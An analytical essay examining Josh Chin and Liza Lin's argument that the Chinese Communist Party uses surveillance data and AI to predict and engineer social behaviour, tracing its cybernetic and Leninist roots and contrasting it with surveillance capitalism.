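# Josh Chin's argument that the Chinese Communist Party seeks to engineer society with AI

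## What Chin and Lin claim the Party wants

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party), which rules China, collects data on its citizens on a very large scale, from street cameras, phone location records, payment apps, chat messages and police files. In their book *Surveillance State* (2022), Wall Street Journal reporters Josh Chin and Liza Lin argue that the Party collects this data so that it can predict how people will behave and then shape that behaviour. They see a larger purpose than most Western reporting, which has treated the data collection as a tool of repression.

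The book began as a newspaper investigation in 2017, when Lin was covering start-ups and had noticed how much money was going into SenseTime, a facial-recognition company. In David Barboza's interview *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its 'All-Seeing' Surveillance State* (2022), the two recalled that a wall-sized screen in SenseTime's office labelled every passer-by and car on the street outside, and that employees told them police forces were buying the software. Chin, who covered politics, did much of the reporting in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the Uyghurs, a Turkic Muslim people, live. Lin, who covered technology, worked on the companies and on rich eastern cities such as Hangzhou.

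### Monitoring, prediction and social engineering

The argument needs to distinguish between several activities that are all called "surveillance". One is monitoring, which means recording what people do so that officials can see it at once or look it up later. In Hangzhou, for example, the chengguan, the officers who enforce rules about street trading and litter, use a camera system called City Eye to detect unlicensed street vendors automatically. The local commander told Chin and Lin that City Eye flagged 19,000 potential violations in six months, while his foot patrols found 2,600 in the same period (*CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin*, China Leadership Monitor, 2022).

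Suppose the city then used several years of these records to predict where vendors would gather on the next warm Friday evening. Prediction here means using collected data to estimate who will cause trouble or what people will want. Officers could get to the corner first, but the vendors would still want to sell and would presumably try the next corner.

Social engineering here means deliberately shaping a population's behaviour toward a planned order. To clear the streets of vendors, for example, a city might double the fine with each offence, post the names of repeat offenders, and offer a cheap stall in a covered market to anyone with a clean record. Some such measures already exist. Dobson (2022) reports in *The Mandarin in the Machine*, a review of Chin and Lin's book, that authorities can shame people who repeatedly leave rubbish or badly parked bicycles on the pavement by posting about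 them on WeChat, the messaging and payment app.

A city can film vendors for years, or fine them into staying home, without forecasting anything. Lin distinguishes monitoring from prediction. She told Barboza that the system is all-seeing "in a retrospective sense", because police can easily retrace a suspect's steps, and that she did not think the predictive policing of Xinjiang had spread uniformly across the country. Hardware is also poor evidence of purpose, because a city that only wanted clear pavements could use the same cameras as one with a plan for how its residents should live. Evidence that the Party has such a plan has to come from what its leaders and theorists say, and from what officials do with the records.

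### The argument

Spread over the book and the interviews that followed it, the argument has roughly this form:

1. The bargain that helped keep the Party in power after 1989, prosperity in place of political reform, is weakening because growth has slowed.
2. The Party believes that with enough data it can foresee threats to its rule and learn what people want without giving them a vote.
3. It acts on its forecasts, with punishment for some people and convenience for others.
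4. Its aim is therefore an engineered society, in which people behave as the Party has planned and have little reason or opportunity to object.

The bargain dates from the weeks after June 1989, when the army cleared pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square in Beijing and killed at least several hundred people. Axios' *Beijing is creating a digital surveillance-based governance model* (2022) summarizes the book as saying that the Party then tacitly offered growth instead of liberal reform, and could deliver it for more than two decades. Growth has since slowed, and debt and demographic pressure threaten to slow it further. Chin and Lin infer that leaders need another reason for people to accept their rule. The proposed reason is a state that makes life safe and convenient and fixes problems before anyone complains.

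Chin and Lin's own chronology shows that slowing growth did not start the project. *The American-Trained Rocket Scientist Who Shaped China's Surveillance System* (2022), an excerpt from their book published by ChinaFile, describes how the Party built up surveillance in the early 2000s, when the economy was booming. It divided neighbourhoods into grids, each with a manager who reported to the police, and connected police bureaus to a national database of every adult. The excerpt traces the motive to the Party's fright in 1989, when the death of an ousted leader set off protests in more than 300 cities. Chin told Barboza that another turning point was a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou in 2011, after which angry commentary online overwhelmed the Party and convinced it that it had to make technology work in its favour. At most, slowing growth explains why the Party now wants the project to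 please people as well as contain them.

The second premise is about what leaders believe. In a passage that Axios quotes, Chin and Lin write that the Party thinks it can mine surveillance data to work out people's wishes in advance "without having to give them a vote or a voice" and can "strangle opposition in the crib". Learning what people want is the more ambitious aim. Rulers can learn from elections and a free press when things are going wrong, but a party that allows neither depends on its own officials, who often have reasons to lie. Friedemann's *Book review of "Surveillance State"* excerpts the book's example, the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, in which around 30 million people died while local officials suppressed reports of starvation. Data from close to 350 million cameras and more than 840 million smartphones, the book's figures for the start of 2020,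 seem to offer the Party a way to get information without relying on its own officials.

Data may not be a substitute for votes. Dobson points out that local officials have an incentive to sabotage the systems that collect it, in case they expose the officials' failings to their superiors. Voting also lets people remove a government as well as inform it, and no amount of data substitutes for that. These objections concern whether data can replace votes, but Chin and Lin need only show that Party leaders believe it can.

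In Democracy Paradox's *Josh Chin on China's Surveillance State* (2023), Chin called the idea of engineering society "a very high-level notion" even inside the Party. He said Party scholars write about it and teach it to the most senior officials, who then think about how to put it into practice, while people lower down think in terms of security and convenience. "The Party believes" is therefore shorthand for what its top officials and theorists believe. A police chief buying cameras to catch thieves is not evidence for or against that belief.

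The Party uses its forecasts very differently from place to place. In Xinjiang the authorities rated Uyghurs by the threat they might pose in future and sent many of those with bad ratings to internment camps, while in Hangzhou related technology helps ambulances through traffic. Chin and Lin write that the same controls can "terrorize or coddle depending on who and where you are". This fits poorly with the idea of shaping behaviour, because rewards and penalties change what people do only if they depend on conduct, and a Uyghur in Xinjiang cannot earn the treatment of a Han Chinese resident of Hangzhou by behaving well. The incentive is easier to see within a single city. Before the pandemic, police outside Xinjiang kept their closest tracking for criminal suspects, known drug users, dissidents and a few other categories, so residents outside those categories mostly experienced the system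 as a convenience.

The step to the fourth premise is the least secure. A party that cared only about staying in power would also look for new sources of support, rely on forecasting, punish opponents and improve public services. To show that the Party wants to engineer society, Chin and Lin need evidence that it is moving people toward some order it has in mind. They cite the camps in Xinjiang, which went well beyond preventing attacks by teaching Mandarin and loyalty to the Party and making detainees denounce Islam. They also cite a line of Party thinking that runs back to the missile scientist Qian Xuesen. Chin told Barboza that Israel tracks Palestinians for reasons of security, whereas in China "security is just one piece of it".

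### Aim, belief and capability

Chin states his thesis most compactly in *Surveillance State* (2022), Mercy Kuo's interview in The Diplomat. He said Chinese leaders "believe they can predict threats and problems before they even arise" and in the end want "a perfectly engineered society" that deals with dissidents automatically and gives everyone who complies a convenient, safe and predictable life. He told Barboza that the Party ultimately wants to "use these technologies to shape behavior; to sort of engineer society".

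These sentences are about what the Party wants and what it thinks data can do. Neither says that the systems work. The same holds for most of the argument. The weakening bargain is a fact about the economy joined to a guess about motive. Faith in forecasting is a belief, and the engineered society is an aim. Only the premise about punishment and convenience touches on capability, and it asks for fairly little: officials must be able to sort people and reach them, but their forecasts need not be right. (Often nobody could tell. If police detain a man because a system rates him a future threat, he never gets the chance to prove it wrong.)

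Chin and Lin don't claim that the Party can already do everything it wants. Much of the vision "remains aspirational", they write in one of the passages that Friedemann copies, and some of it may never materialise. In Shannon Tiezzi's interview *Josh Chin and Liza Lin on China's Domestic Surveillance* (2023), they said that the Chinese government has better access to individuals' data than any other government, but that this access is "far from seamless", because agencies guard their records and their computer systems are often incompatible. Their thesis is about what the Party wants the technology for, so whether a Chinese facial-recognition system fails or works perfectly is little evidence for or against it.

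Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that state media exaggerate or invent some of what the systems can do, but that this hardly matters because people who think the state is watching adjust their behaviour anyway. If so, the Party could shape conduct even with technology that predicts badly. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If both working and broken systems count as support for the thesis, no evidence about how well the technology works could count against it. Testing it therefore requires evidence from documents, budgets and the conduct of officials.

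### Convenience as part of control

Chin and Lin told China Leadership Monitor that the idea that digital surveillance "is about oppression" is a misconception. They were not playing down oppression, and in the same answer they described the campaign in Xinjiang as going beyond what Orwell imagined. They argue that readers who see only the camps will miss what the Party is offering everyone else, and so will misjudge how long the system might last and why other governments might copy it.

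The Party's offer includes real benefits. Chin told Barboza that anyone who lived in China in the 1990s remembers standing in line at a bank for an hour to pay an electricity bill. Paying by phone now takes seconds, and it adds the payment to the records the state can ask to see. People do not think of this as surveillance. The convenience gives them a reason to be content with the government and gives the government data it wants, so the convenient and coercive sides of the system depend on each other. The book's phrases for the two sides, quoted by Dobson, are "coddle and reassure" and "terrorize and remold". In Joyce Chan's interview *The State of Surveillance in China* (2022), Lin said that the Party wants people to be happy but has new tools for keeping control when they are not.

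The good services Chin and Lin describe show that the state doesn't watch people only to punish them, but they are weaker evidence that the Party wants to engineer society. Cities all over the world use sensors to time their traffic lights, and this is not usually taken as evidence that their mayors want to engineer society. Such services are consistent with Chin and Lin's thesis, but also with local officials simply wanting shorter traffic jams.

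### Engineering society and managing it

Chin says "engineer society" in the interviews, and he and Lin use "social engineering" in the excerpt to describe Qian's proposals. The Party's established term, *shehui guanli*, is milder. It is usually translated as social management and means keeping society orderly by combining services, problem-solving and control. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on Chinese politics and technology, traces its current importance to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Party's own near-collapse in 1989. Leaders concluded that they had to detect grievances before these became political challenges, and then decide whether to accommodate them, channel them into forms the state controls, or suppress them.

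Chin and Lin describe something close to this, but engineering a society requires a picture of how people ought to live, while managing it in this sense only requires reacting quickly to whatever happens. Much of the evidence about the early detection of trouble supports both descriptions equally, so Chin and Lin's choice of the stronger verb is an interpretation that they have to defend. Chin's defence is partly historical. He said in CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state* that Mao and other totalitarian leaders of the twentieth century already dreamed of moulding society scientifically, but lacked enough information to try.

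Chin gave the same account of the Party's aim in Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (August 2023). He said the Party collects data to "predict and eradicate problems before they happen", and gave a health crisis, a political protest and a traffic jam as examples. He added that Xinjiang was the one place where the authorities had essentially been arresting people before they had committed a crime.

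Chin's statements about the Party's capability have shifted more. In a China Leadership Monitor interview published on 1 December 2022, he and Lin said it no longer mattered whether people disagreed with Party leader Xi Jinping, because Xi had the tools to enforce his will. They suggested this was why he felt able to keep his strict Covid policy. Protests against that policy had just broken out in several cities. By March 2023, Chin was telling Democracy Paradox that those protests had helped end the policy. He still called the surveillance tools immensely powerful, but said it was much easier to use them "as a stick than as a carrot". The state could find troublemakers and lock down a city, but it probably did not yet have the technology or data to understand a person well enough to guide their behaviour.

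## The cybernetic and Leninist roots of the idea

The belief that rulers with enough data could guide a whole population is older than the technology to collect it. Chin and Lin trace the belief to cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations use information and feedback to control what they do. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the 1940s. Its central idea is the feedback loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set temperature, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and measures again. This works whether the cause is an open window or a frosty night, because both show up as a low reading and repeated correction deals with either.

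In The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, Chin gives the example of shooting down a plane. Measuring and correcting are not enough, because the shell takes time to arrive. If the plane flies at 150 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds to reach it, a gunner who aims straight at the plane will miss by 1.5 kilometres. So engineers collect data on how pilots fly, model what a pilot is likely to do next, and aim at the plane's predicted position. After the gun fires, radar measures the plane's new position, and the system compares it with the forecast and corrects the next shot.

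The example explains why a state that thought in this way would want records of past behaviour as well as a live picture. But the gun only predicts the pilot's path and adjusts its own aim, without controlling how he flies before it hits him. A state that wanted to engineer society would have to steer people's behaviour, so it would need to know how they would respond to each thing it might do. It couldn't learn this from even good forecasts of what people do when left alone.

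### From missiles to society

In Chin and Lin's account, the missile scientist Qian Xuesen brought this way of thinking to the Party. He went to the United States on a scholarship in 1935, became a leading rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and worked on classified weapons projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the military withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist Party membership. He spent the next several years under FBI surveillance, much of it at home in Los Angeles, where he read Wiener and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a book about controlling systems whose parts affect one another. In 1955 the US government let him leave for China, reportedly in exchange for eleven captured airmen, and he built the country's missile programme.

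According to Wang's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, Qian and another returning mathematician discussed on the ship to China how to apply operations research, the mathematics of wartime logistics, to a socialist planned economy. In 1979 Qian proposed to China's legislature a computer network for storing and retrieving people's ideas and suggestions. Chin and Lin attribute a similar hope to the Party, that it can learn what people want without giving them a vote, but Qian's network would presumably have depended on people volunteering their views.

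Qian set out his fuller theory a decade later, in an essay published on 15 April 1989 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He described society as a huge system of economic, political and ideological subsystems, in which a change in one affects the others. In a passage quoted by ChinaFile, he warned that if they do not develop in harmony, society will go "from order to disorder, chaos, and collapse". Hu Yaobang, the ousted leader whose death set off the Tiananmen protests, died the same day. Chin told The China Project that events then followed the theory: inflation had battered the economy, ideas about democracy had unsettled the ideology, and the politics was fractured. The essay may well have looked prophetic to leaders who had nearly lost power. It was also general enough to fit almost any crisis, since every society has an economy, a politics and an ideology, and these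 are usually out of harmony in a crisis.

In 1990 Qian classed human societies as "open complex giant systems", along with the human nervous system and the Milky Way. Such systems are giant and complex because they contain millions of interacting subsystems, and open because those subsystems also interact with the outside world. Engineers can control a rocket, a much smaller and more closed system, largely by mathematics. For society, Qian wrote, "Not even a supercomputer is up to the task", and he expected future computers to fall short as well.

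Qian's remedy, which he called "meta-synthetic", was to add human experts. Economists, sociologists, psychologists, geologists and others would learn systems science, receive data, and build models together. They would use the data and models to turn their qualitative judgements about how society works into quantitative ones. Qian predicted that the natural and social sciences would merge into a new discipline that could predict and optimise social change.

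Qian is therefore an awkward source for a thesis about AI. Chin told Democracy Paradox that Qian thought enough data, the right tools and the right knowledge would let you engineer society "the same way you engineer a missile". But in the 1990 article Qian argued that society was a different kind of system from a missile, and that treating it as the same kind would fail. Hvistendahl (2018) reports in *The Greater Helmsman* that in a 1993 paper Qian recommended AI, then embryonic, for collecting and synthesising large amounts of data. A government that followed him closely would buy AI software but still employ many social scientists. If Party leaders now believe that software can forecast by itself, they have either decided that Qian was too pessimistic or got the belief from somewhere else, perhaps from the companies that sell the software.

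The original cybernetic thinkers in the United States resisted applying the theory to society, Chin told Democracy Paradox, because they thought nobody could get good enough data to try it responsibly. School districts across California nevertheless tried it in the 1960s, Hvistendahl writes, using data-processing programs to help set their budget priorities. The programs cost millions of dollars and collated children's academic records, IQ scores and attendance. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Qian had once worked, helped design them. California eventually scrapped the approach. Gerald Midgley, a systems scientist at the University of Hull, told Hvistendahl that policymakers had started asking about "variables that weren't in the models".

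Somebody has to decide what matters before anyone can measure it, so Midgley's problem would remain even if a government with hundreds of millions of cameras thought it had solved its shortage of data.

### What systems engineers did for the Party

Systems engineering means designing and steering a complex whole by modelling how its parts affect one another. Its clearest effect on Chinese policy was in family planning. In the late 1970s, Song Jian, a missile-guidance expert who had studied cybernetics in the Soviet Union and became Qian's protégé, led a team that used computers to project that China's population would reach four billion by 2080. According to Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics*, Song's model gave a target population of 700 million and implied that only a limit of one child per woman would achieve it. China began to enforce such a limit in 1980.

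The one-child policy worked badly as a feedback loop. Parents hid births, paid bribes or had the child in another district, so the state's count of births was wrong. The fertility rate had peaked ten to fifteen years before the policy began and fell below replacement level in 1990, yet the Party kept the policy with only slight changes for 35 years. According to Palladium, the Party later relaxed it because particular groups and regions asked for leniency, not because of the fertility figures.

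Even here, it is hard to tell how much the science influenced policy. Hvistendahl writes that Song's projections "helped justify" the restrictions, not that they caused them. In her other major example, the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze, systems scientists divided the problem into 14 subsystems, including geology, ecology and migration. They recommended a water level of 175 metres, which the operator adopted, but the Party had already decided to build the dam. Yoshiteru Nakamori, a Japanese systems scientist, told Hvistendahl that researchers in China often study how to carry out a project that politicians have already chosen. The Party may like systems engineering partly because it gives its decisions scientific support.

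### Grid management as a feedback loop

Chin and Lin trace Qian's influence through the Central Party School, the academy for senior officials in Beijing, to the police. After 1989 the Party gave Qian its highest honour for a scientist, ran a "Learn from Qian Xuesen" campaign, and began teaching his ideas at the school. In the ChinaFile excerpt, they see signs of his influence in the neighbourhood grids and in the Golden Projects, a series of national digital infrastructure schemes. The most important for policing was the Golden Shield, which consisted of the national police database and a filter for unwanted internet content. The plan to eventually add speech and facial recognition came some 15 years before police used them in the crackdown on Uyghurs.

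A grid is a feedback loop operated largely by people. In *Smart Governance, Smarter Surveillance*, Bernot and Trevaskes describe grids of about one hectare, somewhat larger than a football pitch, each with a manager, a supervisor, a police officer, a firefighter and helpers from the neighbourhood. Suppose two families on the same staircase quarrel over a leaking pipe. The sensor is the grid manager, who hears the shouting on her rounds, or a neighbour who reports it through an app. The manager enters the report in a computer system connected to the local police and public service bureaus. An official there acts as the decision-maker, comparing the report with the goal of keeping the peace between neighbours and choosing a response. The means of action is a plumber, a mediator or a police officer. A few days later the manager walks past again, and if the families are still shouting, the loop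 repeats.

Another feedback loop can measure the officials themselves. In Daqing, a city in the north-east, residents report hazards such as broken streetlights, and software rates each community's safety. A community can earn five stars if grid staff respond quickly, and a low rating counts against officials who want promotion. The ratings are meant to discipline officials, but they give them a reason to keep difficult cases out of the system as well as to mend streetlights. Leaving those cases out would make the information their superiors receive less reliable.

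None of this requires AI, and it may not have depended on Qian's influence either. Hoffman (2017) notes in *Programming China* that Chinese rulers have used grids for social control since the Song dynasty, which began in the tenth century. When police in several places introduced the modern version in 2001 and 2002, it mostly meant closer monitoring and better data sharing within police bureaus.

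According to Chin and Lin, grid management and the Golden Shield both broke down several times under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012. The high-speed train crash near Wenzhou on 23 July 2011, which Chin calls a turning point, exposed a related weakness, because the public was checking the official account against its own evidence faster than officials could respond. The crash killed forty people and injured 192, according to the sociologist Alvin So. About 250 million people used Weibo, a Twitter-like service, that year. The China Story's *Behind The Great Firewall* recounts that after the authorities had announced a final death toll, users circulated a video in which they said they saw a body falling out of a carriage.

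The Party's project began before the crash. The five-year plan of March 2011 made social management a key objective, and on 1 May Zhou Yongkang, who ran the Party's security apparatus, called for a "social management system" in the Party journal *Qiushi*. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Adaptive Approach to the Information Counter-Revolution* paraphrases him as saying that the system would monitor how happy people were, encourage them to cooperate with the authorities, and shape their decisions relating to stability. Zhou's article is better evidence for Chin and Lin than anything Qian wrote, because Zhou sat on the Party's highest body and had the power to act on what he proposed.

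Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, uses Qian's vocabulary. Xi said in 2013 that deepening reform "is a complex systems engineering problem". Government documents describe the social credit system, a group of schemes that reward and penalise people and companies for their records, as a social systems engineering project. These phrases may mean little more than that a task has many connected parts. Hoffman reports that Xi was more specific in September 2017, when he called for a better capability to "predict and prevent security risks".

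### The Leninist strand

A Leninist party claims to understand society's interests better than society does, and therefore to have the right to lead it without winning elections. It places its own organisation inside ministries, companies, universities and neighbourhoods, and regards any organisation it does not control as a possible rival. The Ideas Letter describes how personal freedoms in China grew along with the private economy while the authorities consistently stopped independent organising. The constitution forbids any challenge to the Party's leadership. Under these rules, a protest about a polluted river can quickly become a threat to the Party's rule. Bernot and Trevaskes connect this to surveillance, arguing that the Party "needs to see everything" in order to "lead everything".

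A Leninist party would want feedback even without cybernetics. Mao's "mass line" called for officials to collect people's views, the Party to turn them into policy, and officials to persuade people to adopt that policy as their own. Hoffman argues that social management is a version of the mass line, a continuous cycle of "shaping, managing and responding". She, rather than Chin, makes the explicit link to Leninism. In interviews, Chin more often mentions Mao, the Soviet Union and East Germany, although Leninist parties governed both of those countries as well as China.

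In Hoffman's account, the Party used systems theory to update ideas it already held, such as the idea that solving one social problem affects all the others. Hoffman also suggests that grid management is an early attempt to automate two older institutions, the rural commune and the work unit, or *danwei*. Under Mao, the work unit allocated goods to its members and classified them as politically good or bad.

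She compares the arrangement to "autonomic computing", IBM's 2001 term for computer systems that manage themselves, much as the body regulates its heartbeat unconsciously. Grid policing, for instance, finds and repairs faults, and social credit gets citizens to regulate their own conduct. She matches IBM's four design objectives to four phrases in the 2011 plan. The comparison helps explain how the parts might fit together, but the match is her own and does not show that the planners had anything like it in mind.

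Every feedback loop needs a goal, and Hoffman and Chin disagree about what the goal is here. Hoffman sees it as keeping the Party in power, whereas Chin sees it as the engineered society itself. In Hoffman's account, the system succeeds if its faults never cause it to collapse. A party with that goal would still shape behaviour, but only as far as its own safety required, and it could let people live in many different ways as long as they did not organise. The growth in personal freedom that The Ideas Letter describes fits Hoffman's account better.

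Evidence from Xi's time in power gives Chin's argument more support. Officials now speak of "social governance" (*shehui zhili*) where they used to speak of social management. Hoffman says the two terms have the same definition and that the change was political. MERICS (2025), the German research institute that published her paper, sees a more substantial change, to a new model that combines Mao-era mobilisation with digital surveillance and Party-led services and aims to make society "internalize" the Party's norms. Bernot and Trevaskes likewise find that moral education is a key function of Xi's programme, which is meant to align people's values and behaviour with what the Party calls Socialist Core Values. These aims go beyond the outward obedience that could satisfy a party that only wanted to avoid collapse.

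### From ideas to intentions

Chin and Lin reason that Qian wanted to engineer society, and that because the Party honoured him and taught his ideas, it wants to do so too. But the Party had plenty of other reasons to honour him. He had given China its missiles, left America on bad terms, and publicly denounced the 1989 protests.

Hu Jintao gave the most direct testimony that a Party leader learned the idea from Qian. Hoffman quotes Hu telling Qian in 2008 that he had heard Qian lecture at the Central Party School in the early 1980s, and connecting Qian's emphasis on the whole system with Hu's own policy of "scientific development". But Hu was paying a courtesy call on a very old man, and the advice he credited to Qian, to take all factors into account, has no particular connection with surveillance.

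There is slightly more evidence of Qian's influence on policing. Palladium reports that police in the early 1980s drew on his "legal systems engineering", which applied systems ideas to law enforcement. Officers on the beat passed information about offenders up to their station chief, who could then organise a pre-emptive strike. Scholars of legal systems engineering acknowledge the debt to Qian, but he founded their field, so they have some interest in his importance. Hvistendahl found few details about which systems engineers the government had consulted on social credit. She wrote that Qian "helped lay the groundwork" for the surveillance state. *Engineering away dissent*, Yong's later review of Chin and Lin's book, goes further and calls him "effectively the father" of it.

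Systems theory also appealed to people with different aims. In the 1980s the think tanks of Hu Yaobang and his fellow reformer Zhao Ziyang promoted it, and Song Jian's team built a model of 114 equations to help the state gradually relax its control of prices. Later Gu Jifa, who had worked on the Three Gorges study, and Zhichang Zhu developed an approach for working out which groups a project would benefit or harm. It is therefore hard to predict whether an official will want to free prices, consult villagers or watch dissidents just from knowing that he thinks of society as a system.

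The Party would probably have built the grids and databases even if Qian had stayed in California. It would still have been frightened by the events of 1989, and it would still have had Mao's neighbourhood organisations, the Soviet and East German examples, and foreign companies eager to sell to its police. Qian's career supports the narrower claim that, from the 1980s, senior officials had a prestigious theory that society could be steered with data. This makes Chin's account of what they believe more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about the officials below them, who by Chin's own account think in terms of security and convenience. The Party's intentions are easier to judge from what leaders like Zhou order and from what earns a grid official in Daqing a promotion.

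Explaining a government by its leaders' habits of mind can also invite a charge of "techno-Orientalism", roughly the portrayal of Asian societies as peculiarly machine-like. Kaiser Kuo, who interviewed Chin and Lin for The China Project, asked whether something in Chinese culture inclined the elite toward social engineering, and how the two would answer that charge. Chin said the thought had never entered his mind. He pointed out that Wiener was an American and that the utopian drive behind Xi's project had precedents in Soviet Russia and East Germany. He found it hard to say whether Chinese culture or politics made leaders more likely to adopt such ideas, but said the ideas were "not in any way unique to China".

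This explains well where the ideas came from, but not why California dropped them and the Party did not. Leninist organisation explains that difference better than culture does. Critics in California could argue publicly that the money should have been spent on teachers, and the state could abandon the scheme without calling its right to govern into question. People who objected to the one-child policy had no comparable way to stop it.

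## How the Party's aim differs from surveillance capitalism

California gave up on running its schools by systems theory, but a few decades later companies there made fortunes by collecting data on people and predicting their behaviour. Chin told Barboza that Silicon Valley "invented behavioral data analytics" and that China stands out because its government uses the data far more comprehensively than any other. If American companies also predict and steer behaviour, Chin and Lin need to show that the Party does it for a different reason.

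Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses the term surveillance capitalism to mean, roughly, profiting from predictions of people's behaviour based on their personal data. In his interview *Surveillance State*, the anthropologist Darren Byler (2023) credits Chin and Lin's book with the argument that Chinese technology companies build on this model, which Google and Facebook pioneered. Byler himself brought in Zuboff to explain the model. Chin's reply dealt with the companies' incentives and mentioned neither her nor the term.

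### How the commercial model works

*Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) traces this business model to Google in 2001. Google already kept records of what people searched for and used them to improve its results. After the dot-com crash, investors pressed the company for revenue, and it began using the same records to make advertisements more relevant to users. Zuboff uses "behavioral surplus" to mean data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

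The next step is to turn the surplus into predictions. According to Zuboff (2020), the first prediction to succeed worldwide was the clickthrough rate, the share of people who click on an advertisement. Suppose a shoe company pays Google a dollar per click. If one viewer in a thousand clicks, showing the advertisement a thousand times earns Google a dollar. If Google can pick out viewers who click at a rate of one in fifty, a thousand showings earn it twenty dollars. The shoe company is the customer, and Zuboff describes the viewers as raw material.

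Competition then pushes companies to predict behaviour better, so they collect more data, and more kinds of it, including people's movements, voices and moods. Eventually, Zuboff argues, they discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. For example, a phone might show a "buy" button just as a runner finishes a run and feels good. The makers of the game Pokémon Go led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

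Zuboff's evidence for this last step is weaker. Much of it comes from people in the industry, who have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain as saying "You can make people do things with this technology", but he went on to mention a figure of five per cent of people. Influencing that many could be worth a lot to a drugstore, but it would do little to help a government engineer society.

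### Profit and order

Companies also steer people, but Zuboff says they do it to produce commercial results rather than to make people conform to social norms. A company that leads a player to a burger restaurant will lead him to a salad bar instead if the salad bar pays more, because it has no view about how he ought to live. Zuboff contrasts this indifference with totalitarianism, a political project that used violence and sought people's inner devotion.

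The camps in Xinjiang, with their political indoctrination, clearly belong on the totalitarian side of Zuboff's line, but the traffic lights in Hangzhou don't obviously belong on either side. The Party also uses many of its forecasts to prevent what they predict. A shoe company that predicts a sale hopes it will happen, whereas police who predict a protest try to stop it.

Chinese technology companies want profit as much as American ones do. Chin told Byler that Alibaba, the e-commerce company, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, look to Silicon Valley for inspiration, and that they built all-in-one apps partly because daily life in China used to be inconvenient. Then they found they could sell their data to officials as a "behavioural crystal ball". These sales are lucrative because the domestic security budget rivals the military one. Companies also need to serve the state, since no successful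 technology company lasts long in China without proving useful to the Party. In Zuboff's terms, the government has become another customer for predictions. The same forecast can make money for Alibaba and help the Party keep order, so the difference in purpose is between companies and the Party more than between America and China.

Stanger (2022) disputes Zuboff's account, arguing that capitalism can't be the cause of surveillance because governments with planned economies want data just as much, citing China as her example. China is an awkward example because so much of its data comes from profit-seeking private companies. Still, the Golden Shield and the neighbourhood grids began before Alibaba and Tencent had much data to sell, which suggests that the Party would have wanted data without them.

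### Who holds the data and who can refuse it

Lin told Barboza that in the United States, companies and government bodies each hold part of the data, whereas the Party has "almost unfettered access" to all of it. China's telecom companies are state-owned and can locate a phone by its SIM card. A central database holds the name, age, address and biometric photograph of every adult. China Leadership Monitor quotes Chin and Lin as saying that not even the US government has such a database. Chin told the philosopher Evan Selinger, in Selinger's *A warning from China's surveillance state*, that China's mobile payment systems, another source of records, handle ten times Mastercard's global volume.

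Chin and Lin put the number of cameras in China at about 400 million, or roughly one for every three or four people. (In Barboza's transcript, Lin says half a million, presumably a slip.) Lin told CBS News that government agencies, mainly the police, own most of China's street cameras, while many in the United States are doorbell cameras that belong to householders. An American detective who wants to follow a suspect down a street may have to ask several householders, or Amazon, which sells the doorbells, for footage, but a Chinese detective can often use footage the police already own.

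The main difference between China and the United States in police access to company data is who must approve a request. Lin said that police in both countries can ask a technology company for a suspect's records, but American police need approval from a judge or court, while in China a senior police officer can give it. National security and intelligence laws also oblige Chinese companies to hand over data. Chin and Lin told Tiezzi that it is as if Google, Facebook and Amazon pooled their data and offered it to the government "with effectively zero protections". In the same interview, they said that Chinese companies are even more protective of their data than government agencies are. These two statements are compatible if companies resist routine sharing but cannot easily refuse a specific police demand.

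Ordinary users in either country can do little to refuse data collection. Zuboff regards privacy policies and user agreements as meaningless as consent, and few people can manage without a phone. But an American company can challenge a government demand for data in court, which sometimes benefits the user.

### What happens to people whom the system flags

If Google wrongly identifies someone as a likely buyer of running shoes, they see an advertisement they don't want. Commercial systems can do worse. Zuboff gives the example of a car whose engine shuts down remotely when the driver is late with an insurance payment. In Xinjiang, the penalty could be internment. One system that Chin and Lin examined sorted people into "safe", "average" and "unsafe". Chin told CBS News that someone might be rated unsafe for buying petrol too often, having a Koran on their phone or knowing the wrong people.

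American police also act on the output of software. In his interview for The China Project, Kaiser Kuo discussed a case from the book in which prosecutors charged a man in the Bronx with stealing socks from a TJ Maxx after facial-recognition software processed a security-camera image. The man had a public defender, Kaitlin Jackson, to argue his case, while a Uyghur rated "unsafe" had nobody who could do this. The software in the Bronx may have been no more reliable than the system in Xinjiang, but the case had to go through a court before the man could be punished.

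Some people in China may trust software more because they doubt the courts. Chin told Kuo that judicial officials there face intense political pressure and corruption, so an algorithm can look impartial by comparison. He thought this impression was often wrong.

### How the Party turned anger about privacy on companies

Chin and Lin initially assumed that people in China didn't care much about privacy. A website called Water Droplet Livestream, run by the security company Qihoo, seemed to confirm this. Qihoo sold cheap cameras that let people check their homes or shops over the internet, and it made the video public by default. Anyone could watch apartments, yoga studios and wig shops around the country, often without the owners realising. The artist Xu Bing downloaded enough of the footage to make a feature film, *Dragonfly Eyes*. Then a woman wrote a furious post about the site, pointing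 out that it showed young girls in dance classes. The post went viral, and Qihoo shut the site down within weeks.

Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, caused similar anger by saying, in Kuo's paraphrase, that Chinese people are generally willing to trade privacy for convenience. In the harsher version Chin gave CBS News, Li said that customers don't care what companies do with their data, so companies can do anything they like. The public reaction suggested that Li was wrong about many Chinese people. Byler cites a 350 per cent rise in the use of the Chinese word for privacy in books between 2010 and 2019, although Chin thought this mostly reflected the concerns of intellectuals.

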